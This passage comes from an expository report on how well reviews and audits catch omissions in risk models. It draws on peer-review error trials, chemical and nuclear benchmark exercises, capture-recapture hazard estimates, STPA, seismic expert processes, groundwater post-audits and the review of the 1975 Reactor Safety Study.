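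To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was and watched people generate causes of a fault and sort causes into categories. They concluded that availability broadly threatened estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity added to the problem wherever the designers of a fault tree couldn't eliminate it. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like.

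The credibility result is the most useful one for designing an audit. It suggests that trust in the author was not why people overlooked gaps, so telling auditors to be suspicious is unlikely to help them think of a missing scenario. People from another plant or profession might think of it, and a structured search might also find it. However, a laboratory cover story is a weak stand-in for the authority of an official risk assessment, so trust may matter more in practice than it did in the experiment.

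Availability also suggests which hazards an unaided auditor will miss. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in the 1960s. He found that managers seemed to worry about losses only as large as those from recent floods, and wrote of the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". An auditor who lived near the invented plant might pass it for the same reason. News coverage may have a similar influence. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged that accidents killed as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Their errors resembled the pattern of coverage in two newspapers, though the researchers cautioned that this doesn't prove the newspapers caused the errors.

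Ambiguity about where a cause belongs partly excuses the participants, because some of the causes they seemed to forget they had only placed under other branches. In a real risk model, the same ambiguity can do harm. Fault trees sort failures by function, but some of the worst causes affect several functions at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the designers had not kept the control cables apart. An auditor working through a tree with one branch for each cooling system could find every branch satisfactory and never consider a fire that disables them all.

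### Errors planted in manuscripts

Participants in the fault-tree experiments were asked to give percentages, but not to look for flaws in the tree, which is an auditor's job. Trials at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) are closer to an audit, because the participants were experienced reviewers doing a task much like their usual one.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) used three published reports of randomised trials, disguised and with nine major and five minor errors inserted in each. Just over 600 reviewers agreed to take part. After they had all reviewed the first paper, one group received a full-day workshop, another a self-teaching package and the third no training. The second paper followed two or three months after the training, and the third about six months after that.

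Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%, according to a later analysis of the same trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008). They averaged 2.71 in the second paper and 3.0 in the third. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed, so the later averages are probably somewhat higher than they would have been if everyone had stayed.

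Training helped a little. On the second paper, the self-taught group found 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. On the third paper the figures were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier performance and multiple comparisons. Cochrane's systematic review, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), reports 3.25 errors for trained reviewers and 2.7 for untrained ones. It calls this a possible slight improvement and rates the evidence as low-certainty. Even the trained reviewers missed nearly two-thirds of the major errors, though about four-fifths of each trained group had thought their reviews would improve.

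The choice of reviewer may matter more than a day's training. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the number found in the first paper would have had a standard deviation of about 1.4. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, reports that it was 1.9. So the successes were concentrated among certain reviewers, who were more skilled or tried harder. This fits earlier observational research, mentioned by Schroter and colleagues, that linked better reviewing to extended training in epidemiology and statistics.

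BMJ editors had run a similar test in 1998, using one paper with eight errors. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports changed the number of errors they found.

### Wrong statements and missing context

These averages combine very different kinds of error. In all three papers of the later trial, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how the study allocated participants to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. By contrast, Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to detect errors about the study's context.

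This is roughly what one would expect from how reviewers learn their work. Courses on clinical trials teach people early on to check randomisation, and the manuscript has a passage describing it. Context lies largely outside the manuscript, so a reviewer has to know it already. In a risk model, the equivalent of biased randomisation would be a failure rate taken from the wrong kind of pump, while the missing flood is much more like an error of context.

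Fred Arthur drew a similar distinction in *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*. He separated errors in the study itself, which ordinary statistical analysis can detect, from what he called mental model errors, which lie in the background beliefs that make a finding plausible or implausible. Reviewers handled the study errors better, but he looked at only 12 articles, so this result is at most suggestive. His mental model errors are the closest concept in this literature to structural model error.

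Cochrane found two trials in which journals emailed reviewers to remind them to check the items on a reporting checklist, which should help with omissions because it lists what ought to be there. Across 421 manuscripts, the share of items adequately reported rose by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −2 to 6). This is disappointing, but the result also depends on whether authors did what the reviewers asked. The trials tested only reminders to use a checklist, a much weaker intervention than making someone fill in every row.

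### From manuscripts to risk models

There are reasons to think 29% is too low, and others to think it is too high, to use as the detection rate of a technical peer review in the formula for what a pass is worth.

Reviewers in the BMJ trial spent just under two hours on a paper, trained or not, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis. They were unpaid, they knew the paper was part of a study, and nobody would come to harm if they missed something. A team auditing a reactor has far more time and can question the analysts. Some reviewers also stopped early. One participant in the eight-error test explained in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that he had listed three fatal flaws, said there were more, and offered to go through them if the journal wanted. Counting errors would score him as having missed five, although he had already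 given the editor enough information to reject the paper.

Whether reviewers know they are being tested probably matters less. The reviewers in 1998 did not know that the paper was a test, and they found about a quarter of the errors, close to the 29% found by reviewers who did know.

On the other hand, a paper with nine major errors is easy to reject. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of catching each error will catch at least one about 95% of the time. Of the untrained reviewers, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, although they had found fewer than a quarter of its major errors. A risk model may have only one serious omission, which would give a reviewer only one chance to catch a serious error.

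Peer review and audits also differ in what happens afterwards. Rejecting a bad paper removes all its errors, including those nobody noticed. After an audit, regulators and companies more often ask the analysts to fix what the auditor found. If the auditor finds three of nine errors and the analysts correct them, the other six stay in a document that has now passed an independent review.

The BMJ trials also could not measure false alarms, because every test paper was flawed. The self-taught group recommended rejecting the second paper 92% of the time, against 76% for untrained reviewers. They did find more errors, but some of the increase in rejections may have come from being harsher in general. Separating the two effects would have required including a sound paper.

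The fault-tree and planted-error studies are also limited because the experimenters knew what was missing. They could only remove a branch or insert a fault that somebody had already thought of and that specialists would recognise once they saw it. The results therefore apply to scenarios that a better search would have found. They don't measure how often reviewers miss scenarios that nobody has described, and it is hard to see how an experiment could. But if reviewers often miss a car's ignition system, there is little reason to expect them to do better with something less familiar.

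### Answering for the method or for the result

Reviewers might notice more if they, or the analysts, had to answer for their work. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people must justify how they reached a judgement, from outcome accountability, where they are judged only on the result. Process audits impose process accountability, which laboratory studies long favoured on the grounds that pressure for results makes people anxious and narrows their thinking. In a 1996 study of both kinds, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no guidance.

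Later work is less favourable to process accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different accountability rules in a ten-month tournament with up to 137 questions on world events. Forecasters under process accountability were judged on how well they followed a set of guidelines, one of which was to look for comparison cases showing how often such events happen. Forecasters under outcome accountability received the same guidelines but were judged only on accuracy. Both groups did better than forecasters who were not held accountable, but the outcome group was more accurate than the process group, and its lead grew over time.

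Before the tournament, Chang and colleagues predicted this pattern, because earlier research suggested that people who answer to well-defined guidelines settle into following them. If things go wrong, they can say they did what best practice required. This is close to Garrick's worry about compliance. The tournament bears on omissions only indirectly, since the experimenters measured accuracy and not what people had left out. But a forecaster who stops at the last item on the guidelines is unlikely to find a scenario that isn't on them.

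The benefit of process accountability also seems to depend on the task. In three experiments, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that it improved judgements when each piece of evidence counted separately, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. Estimating how often a single generator fails to start is one of the simpler tasks, but noticing that two generators share a fuel tank is more like the complex ones, where structural errors tend to occur. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no benefit at all.

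Process accountability's one advantage in the tournament was better knowledge sharing. When forecasters had to defend their reasoning, people who read their explanations became more accurate. An audit regime may therefore do some good even before an audit, by making analysts write down their reasoning in a form that outsiders with different experience can use. Forecasters held accountable for both method and results were more accurate than those held accountable for method alone, and shared knowledge better than those held accountable for results alone.

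Catastrophe analysts have no outcomes to check their estimates against, but their auditors could still get feedback on their own performance. An organisation could remove a known scenario from a copy of its risk model, give the auditors that copy along with some intact ones, and record how often they report something missing from each. The BMJ did most of this with manuscripts at modest cost. Adding intact copies would also reveal false alarms, which the BMJ's trials could not measure.

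## Comparisons of independent teams and methods that search for omissions

Comparing the work of independent teams can reveal both real gaps and gaps that experimenters plant. In a benchmark exercise, several teams separately assess the same installation and then compare their results.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The European ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001) examined in unusual detail why its teams disagreed. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from six countries assessed a real storage site for ammonia, a toxic gas used to make fertiliser. The site had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once, and searched for hazards using their usual methods.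 They compared their lists of hazards at a workshop before calculating the risk.

Every team found the most important hazardous events, so Lauridsen and colleagues could rule out missing scenarios as a reason the teams disagreed about the risk to people outside the plant. This is encouraging for independent reanalysis, because the search methods ranged from standard checklists to structured brainstorming. But ammonia stores are a familiar kind of plant, and all seven teams may have missed the same event.

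The teams also agreed much more on events, such as a tank rupture, than on what might cause them. Lauridsen and colleagues warn in a footnote that extending their finding to accident prevention would be misleading, because the search methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and ways to prevent them. In the invented nuclear plant, seven teams would surely all list core damage but might not all list a flood as a cause.

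Six of the teams estimated frequencies for the same eleven events, and their estimates varied widely. For two of the events, the highest estimate was at least 20,000 times the lowest. Some of the variation arose because the teams lacked facts about the plant. For one pipe, they assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one team assumed that the pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year. The project then specified such facts for all the teams, and they recalculated their estimates.

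| Event | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | After common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Rupture of a truck tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Across all eleven events, the median ratio fell from about 150 to 44. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as roughly a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck unloading arm. Their figures look a little worse than that, because the ship's arm also stayed well above a factor of 100 and the disagreement about the truck tank grew.

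One team's estimate for failure of the truck unloading arm was 350 times higher than the next highest, largely because the team listed more causes. It split the failure into four: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. General failure data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. The other five estimates differed by a factor of only 40.

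Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and they may be right. But the agreement among the other teams is poor evidence against it if they left out those causes. The seventh team, which counted safety barriers instead of estimating frequencies, also judged that a single failure could cause this accident. This supports the estimate only weakly, because the team rated the rupture of a truck tank almost as badly, and the other six all considered that the least likely event.

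Even when the teams listed the same scenario, they sometimes defined it differently. For "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank failed but the outer concrete wall held, and one assumed that 40% of the roof broke. The teams' estimates of how far a lethal concentration would spread ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres.

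Lauridsen and colleagues could not measure how much of the total spread came from different lists and how much from different numbers, because the models' sets of basic events differed too much for the project to give them all the same inputs. Instead, they rated each source of uncertainty with stars, giving five to the definition of the scenario, the most of any factor, and two to differences in hazard identification. So very little of the disagreement about risk outside the plant came from missing events, but much of it was structural, because teams had used the same name for different scenarios.

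The disagreement mattered for only some decisions. The project had deliberately exaggerated the local population, and all six teams that calculated the risk to those residents found the site well above the Dutch limit. For an accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, their estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 people affected, against a limit of 10. But a planner drawing a safety zone around the pressurised tanks would have obtained a radius of 570 metres from one team's figures and 3,800 metres from another's.

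### Earlier and later exercises

ASSURANCE followed a similar exercise that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran from 1988 to 1990. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the 11 teams in the earlier exercise produced very different results, but the organisers could not analyse the causes in enough detail.

The Centre had also run four exercises on nuclear assessments, summarised in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991). They covered system reliability, failures with a common cause, human error and accident sequences. In the second (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987), ten teams analysed the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany for dependent failures, like those of the two generators with a shared fuel tank.

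Lauridsen and colleagues cite an early exercise on system reliability in which the error ranges that individual teams gave were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. A reviewer with only one of those reports would have seen a modest range and had no sign of how far the other teams' estimates were from it.

Scenario lists can also differ so much that nobody can compare the results. *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods Applied to a Virtual Hydrogen Refuelling* (Ham, Marangon and colleagues, 2019) describes nine organisations' assessments of an imaginary filling station for hydrogen cars. The University of Pisa put more than 20 scenarios in the red area of its risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. The Norwegian company GexCon put every event in the green area, meaning that the risk was acceptable. The two had divided the axes of the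 grid quite differently, so their results disagree less than they seem to.

Ham and colleagues then added a second stage in which all the teams analysed the same few scenarios. This made the physical modelling easier to compare, but it removed any test of whether the teams could find scenarios themselves. The common events in ASSURANCE had the same drawback.

### Estimating what both teams missed

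Two lists can give a rough estimate of how many hazards neither team found. Biologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied it to hazards. If one team finds N₁ hazards, the other finds N₂, and N₁₂ are on both lists, the estimated total is

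N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

Suppose team A finds 20 hazards, team B finds 18, and they share 12. Team B found 12 of A's 20, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all the hazards that exist, then its 18 are 60% of the total, which must be 30. The two lists together contain 20 + 18 − 12 = 26 different hazards, so both teams missed about four.

This estimate is too low if the teams share a blind spot. Suppose there are ten more hazards that neither team could have found, perhaps because both learned from textbooks that omit floods. The true total is now 40, but A still finds 20, B still finds 18, and 12 are on both lists, so the estimate stays at 30. The teams would think they had found 87% of the hazards when they had found 65%. Agreement between the tsunami estimates for two nearby nuclear plants could mislead people in the same way if both plants used the same method.

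The estimate can be far too low even if each team has some chance of finding every hazard. Suppose that 20 of the 40 hazards are easy and each team has an 80% chance of finding each of them, while the other 20 are hard and the chance is 10%. On average, each team finds 18 hazards and 13 of these are shared, so together they find 23. The formula gives a total of 25, which suggests that two hazards remain, when in fact 17 do. The estimate can also be too high, for example if electricians and hydrologists each search where the other group doesn't and so share very few hazards.

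Caseley and colleagues tried the method on two contractors competing to supply equipment to the British Ministry of Defence. Midway through the competition, one contractor had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 68. These midway counts exclude some optional features that the customer later dropped. By the end, the lists had 40 and 41 hazards with 35 in common, for an estimated total of 47. They thought the search had probably matured, and put each contractor's detection rate at 85% or slightly more.

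The fall from 68 to 47 is odd because the user requirement had not changed. The contractors may have merged some hazards or changed their designs. A different auditor also matched the second pair of lists, and an auditor who more readily treats two descriptions as the same hazard will find more matches and a lower total. The contractors worked to the same safety standard with similar methods. Caseley and colleagues count this in favour of the comparison, but it also makes the contractors more likely to miss the same hazards.

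Even so, the comparison took little effort and was useful. One contractor had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, and the ministry told the winner about its potential omissions.

Two healthcare studies had less favorable results. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) had two matched groups of five people examine the same blood-thinning clinic, each with a different search method. One group found 61 risks and the other 72, and fewer than half of the risks on either list matched a risk on the other. If 30 matched, the formula gives a total of about 146 risks, of which the groups had found 103. That estimate is uncertain because the two researchers who compared the lists at first agreed only moderately on what counted as a match.

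The other study, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), compared hazard lists with incident reports. Two hospital teams had separately used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to examine how staff give two antibiotics. In FMEA, a team goes through a process step by step and considers how each step could fail. Of 22 reported incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had thought of. The teams' lists overlapped little, according to Potts and colleagues, so the formula would at least have indicated that much was missing, but not that omitted doses were part of it.

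Software engineers have also had trouble using these estimates for defects in programs. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* describes a known tendency towards extreme over- and underestimates. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) pointed out that few studies had compared the predicted number of remaining defects with the actual number. The National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* explains that having several lists helps because statisticians can then model the dependence between them. But a hazard that every team would miss is absent from all the lists, however many there are.

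Most organisations make only one list of hazards. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 49 of 62 studies used only one search method.

### Sensitivity auditing

Ordinary sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs to see which ones affect the result most. It can't vary an input that the model doesn't have, so no amount of it would reveal the missing flood. Even within the model, as Lo Piano explains in *Sensitivity auditing*, the analyst must decide which inputs to treat as uncertain and what ranges to give them. Andrea Saltelli and colleagues developed sensitivity auditing to question these choices, and also the model's framing and purpose. It has seven rules:

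1. Check whether people are using the model rhetorically, for instance to make a decision they have already taken look precise.
2. Hunt for assumptions, especially unstated ones.
3. Look for "garbage in, garbage out", including uncertainty ranges that someone has adjusted to get a convenient answer.
4. Find the assumptions that matter most before critics do.
5. Make the model open enough for outsiders to examine.
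6. "Do the right sums", which means checking that the model answers the question people need answered.
7. Carry out a full uncertainty and sensitivity analysis.

In the invented plant, the second rule could expose the assumption that the generators fail independently. The sixth might expose the flood if someone asked why a report on core damage considered only equipment failures. But an auditor who knew nothing about the river could follow all seven rules and still miss the flood.

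The evidence for the method is thin. *Sensitivity auditing* (2021), a separate preprint, presents it as "up to" the tasks of acknowledging a model's limits, avoiding over-interpretation, and evaluating how robust the conclusions are. Nobody seems to have tested this by counting how many omissions auditors find with and without the checklist. The developers illustrate the rules with examples, which can show that the questions sometimes expose a bad model, but not how often they miss a fault.

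Another objection is that whether a model does "the right sums" depends partly on values, so two auditors could reach opposite verdicts. The developers accept that value judgements are involved. Their answer is to make those judgements explicit and to bring in people from outside the discipline, since ordinary peer review tends to leave such judgements hidden. This seems a sound approach to omitted scenarios, because a local resident may know about a flood that the engineers do not.

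### Searching for unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), invented by the engineer Nancy Leveson, is a more structured search. Leveson gives it the same goal as any other hazard analysis, identifying the scenarios that lead to hazards and losses (*STPA Primer*, 2013), but a different theory of what causes accidents. Fault trees mainly cover things that break, whereas STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur while every component works as its designers intended. For example, software might open a valve exactly as programmed, but at a moment the programmers never considered.

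Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a study of a radiotherapy system, the losses include harm to the patient, and the hazards include treating the wrong patient and giving the wrong dose. The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram showing which parts of the system, including people, give commands to which others and what information they get back.

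Next they take each command in turn and ask whether it could be dangerous in any of four ways:

- The controller does not give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it should not.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Each "yes" is an unsafe control action. In the last step, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about, for example through a false sensor reading, and why a correct command might have no effect. In the invented plant, asking why the second generator might not respond to a start command could lead them to the shared fuel tank or to water in the generator room. But this step depends on the analysts' own knowledge and imagination, as drawing a fault tree does.

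The *STPA Handbook*, written by the method's developers, says that in all the comparisons with fault trees and other traditional methods, STPA found every causal scenario that the older method found and many more. Many of the extra scenarios involved software or did not depend on anything failing.

Other evidence is more mixed. Teikari, who reviewed STPA for the Finnish research institute VTT with nuclear control systems in mind, reported that experience with it in practice was very positive and that in some systems it had found faults the traditional methods ignored. But when Sulaman, Beer and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on the same system for preventing car collisions, the results were similar. Sulaman's *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* describes the STPA half of that comparison, which found 14 inadequate control commands or events in its first step with moderate effort. Sulaman worked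 on both halves, so ideas from one may have carried over into the other and made the methods look more alike than they are.

Counting what each method finds is also a crude test. Potts and colleagues saw one method list two risks where the other listed one, so a longer list may only divide the same risks more finely. The items counted may not even be scenarios. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) measured how well 21 students identified software safety requirements using STPA, fault trees and FMEA, which has little bearing on whether professionals would identify a flood scenario.

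Critics can also argue that fault trees and FMEA are too weak a baseline for judging STPA. A post on a safety engineers' mailing list, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, maintains that neither is a method for identifying all the hazards in the first place, whereas STPA is one of several that are. But the post adds that, in the writer's experience, development engineers follow the guidance, fix whatever problems it reveals, and behave as if no others existed. If people use the older methods that way, the comparison does reflect practice, but it still doesn't show whether STPA is better than HAZOP, which was designed for finding hazards.

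HAZOP (hazard and operability study) has at least been tested against real accidents. A team takes each part of a process and asks what would happen if the flow, pressure or temperature departed from the plan. Caseley and colleagues report experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one of his cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. A comparable figure for STPA would be much more informative than another count of items, but it would still cover only hazards that had already caused accidents.

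### Keeping rival models of earthquakes

Earthquake specialists often disagree about which of several models of the same hazard is right. An analyst who picks one makes a structural error if that model is wrong. In the mid-1990s, the NRC, the US Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute sponsored a study of how to use expert judgement in such cases. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) designed a process with four levels of effort, which the NRC now recommends for new probabilistic models of earthquake hazard.

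At the higher levels, the organisers collect the data and hold workshops where proponents argue for rival models. Evaluators question the proponents and then build a logic tree, in which each branch is a rival model with a weight. A peer review panel follows the work so that it can object before the model is finished. A US Geological Survey report (USGS, 2009) describes the aim as finding the "center, body, and range" of views in the informed technical community.

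Suppose one model puts the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. If the evaluators give them weights of 70% and 30%, the average is

0.7 × 1/10,000 + 0.3 × 1/1,000 = 3.7 in 10,000

The less favoured model supplies four-fifths of the total. A team that kept only its preferred model would have reported about a quarter of the risk. So the process protects against dropping a minority view for convenience. But a model that nobody in the informed community has proposed gets no branch and adds nothing to the average.

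No trial seems to have compared the number of hazards found by a SSHAC study with the number found by another method. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* comes closest, comparing the amount of uncertainty in 30 studies at various levels. Auditors can use this as a benchmark to question a study with an unusually narrow range. But a wide range may still come from models that all leave out the same fault line.

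The best-known dispute over the process concerns PEGASOS, a study of earthquake hazard at four Swiss nuclear sites that used the highest SSHAC level. Before its report was public, J.-U. Klügel attacked the method and the results in *Engineering Geology*. Critics argued that the results were useless for decisions, and that experts' judgements need validation because experts are prone to bias like anyone else.

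Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*, replied that Klügel had misunderstood the role of uncertainty. They also rejected his validation exercises as merely separate hazard calculations with different assumptions. If that description is fair, they had good reason to reject them, because a disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is wrong. For the same reason, agreement with another model wouldn't validate PEGASOS.

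A follow-up project refined the study, and this time the Swiss regulator's review team criticised the work of one expert group, SP1. As a result, it was decided that SP1's work should not be used for hazard calculations and risk assessments. swissnuclear (2015) published the project's response, which includes a timeline of when the experts had considered problems with the earthquake catalogue, a comparison with a newer model, and a list of criticisms that the project considered insignificant. The regulator therefore still had to examine the substance for itself, despite the elaborate expert process.

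## How reviewed models and audited plants fared later

Groundwater hydrologists sometimes do a "post-audit", in which they compare an old model's forecast with what the wells have shown since. A post-audit starts from a model rather than a disaster, so it may find that the forecast was right or wrong, and a collection of them gives some idea of how often a respectable model has the wrong structure. Banks can run a similar check on their risk models every trading day. There is much less evidence for reactors, and a good part of it comes from re-examinations after an accident elsewhere.

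### Groundwater models and later measurements

A groundwater model is based on a conceptual model, the analyst's picture of which rock layers hold water, how they connect, and where water enters and leaves. The conceptual model serves the same purpose as the scenario list and event trees in a reactor assessment. The analyst turns it into equations, then calibrates them by adjusting numbers such as rock permeability until the model reproduces past water levels.

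In *The conceptualization model problem*, Bredehoeft (2005) defined a "surprise" as new data that invalidate the prevailing conceptual model. From what he called limited empirical data, he concluded that surprises occur in 20–30% of model analyses. Voss rounded this to a quarter in *The future of hydrogeology*, his introduction to the same journal issue.

That is well above the 10% chance of a serious flaw assumed in the audit example. If a quarter of analyses are flawed, one that passes an audit still has a 21% chance of being flawed if the audit finds a fifth of flaws, and a 6% chance if it finds four-fifths. The comparison is rough, since a surprise need not change the decision the model was meant to support. Bredehoeft thinks models are still usable, but that the problem adds an uncertainty which many people fail to recognise and which grows for long-term predictions.

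The figure could be too high because hydrologists may be more likely to write up a model that failed in an interesting way. It could also be too low, because a wrong model produces no surprise if nobody checks it again. Voss points out that analysts generally use all the existing data to build and calibrate a complex model, and rarely check it against new data.

New measurements expose these errors. A model of the Sundre aquifer in North Dakota predicted that leakage from the aquifer above would supply 98 to 99% of the water pumped out. *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota* found that leakage supplied 33%. Between 35 and 53% flowed in sideways through the aquifer itself, and the rest came from storage or bedrock. The post-auditors blamed an inadequate conceptual model. At the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, hydrologists had thought a layer of dry volcanic rock would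 keep contaminants out of the groundwater. They began to doubt this when traces turned up in some test wells during 30 years of monitoring.

Post-auditors can't always tell which part of a model failed. In *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, Konikow (1986) thought wrong assumptions about future pumping probably did not explain all of one forecast's error. He suggested that the model might have gone wrong by treating a three-dimensional problem as two-dimensional or by ignoring how land sinks, both of which would be structural errors.

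A reviewer could easily have passed such models, because calibration hides the fault. Bredehoeft (2003), in *From Models to Performance Assessment*, warned that analysts can often calibrate a wrong conceptual model adequately. Suppose a town pumps the same amount of water every day and its well levels have stayed steady for ten years. One model has all the water coming from the layer above, and another has a third coming from above and the rest from the side. With the right permeabilities, both will match the ten-year record, and they may disagree only when the upper layer starts to dry out. The USGS's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* notes that post-audits commonly find the calibration period was too short to capture the important behaviour. *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (1992) concludes from case histories in South Dakota, New Mexico and California that testing can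 show a model is wrong but never that it is right, because more than one model can fit the data.

The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007), from the American science academies, reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency had traditionally started evaluating models only when someone was building or applying them. By then, a wrong conceptual model is hard to find and even harder to fix. The committee wanted evaluation to begin when people first define the problem. It also warned that people easily overlook uncertainty about a model's structure, especially when nobody has built an alternative.

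Reviewers catch some structural errors. Bekesi (2025) describes how five government hydrogeologists, with about 150 years of combined experience, compiled a list of common faults from reviews of more than 40 groundwater models for mines. The list includes errors and omissions in the conceptual model and mistakes in turning it into a numerical one. Experienced specialists can therefore find structural errors before well data reveal them, though the list doesn't show how many they missed.

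Bredehoeft saw no ready remedy except to collect as much data as possible, by every applicable method, and to stay willing to revise the conceptual model. A process audit can't supply the data, but an auditor could ask which measurement would prove the model wrong and whether anyone has taken it.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The best-documented review of a nuclear risk model examined the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The US Atomic Energy Commission started the study in 1972 and recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes it as the first probabilistic risk assessment of its kind. The study took three years, cost millions of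 dollars and produced a report nearly a foot thick.

The NRC, which had by then replaced the older commission, called it "a soundly based and impressive work" in a press release. According to the release, someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance each year of a fatal injury from a reactor accident. The NRC also said it had carefully considered all of the more than 1,800 pages of comments it received.

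Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary, and in July 1977 the NRC set up a group of seven to review it. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, which had about a year to do the work. Its members included a man from the electricity industry's research institute and Frank von Hippel of Princeton, who was more sceptical than the rest. The group had unusual freedom for a technical peer review, and Lewis thanked the commissioners for never trying to influence it.

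Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of using fault trees and event trees but thought Rasmussen's team had applied them poorly. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis told an interviewer it was "exactly right" that the findings might be correct but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

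The reviewers found several structural errors. One concerned the Browns Ferry fire, which happened in 1975. Seven of the eleven available pressure relief valves failed early in the fire, and the last four failed after five and a half hours. Rasmussen's team wanted to know how likely those four had been to fail sooner, when the reactor was boiling off coolant faster. They assumed that failures occur at random at a constant rate, with an average time to failure t₀ equal to the one time observed:

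P(failure before t) = 1 − e^(−t/t₀), with t₀ = 5.5 hours

This gives a 63% chance of failure within the first five and a half hours. But the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and they failed because repeated use had emptied it. The timing had a definite cause, so a formula for random failures was the wrong model. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

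Rasmussen's team also erred in extending its results from the two reactors it had studied in detail to 98 others without estimating the extra uncertainty. One of the two had a device that automatically stopped certain pumps. In accidents where the reactor fails to shut down, this device cut the calculated probability of a core melt by a factor of ten. Many of the other reactors did not have the device in 1975, and some still lacked it three years later.

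The group also caught a plain calculation error. The study's staff had replied to a critic that radioactive strontium from an accident would stay well below the permitted level in a small river. Lewis and colleagues redid the calculation with the study's own numbers and got ten times the permitted level.

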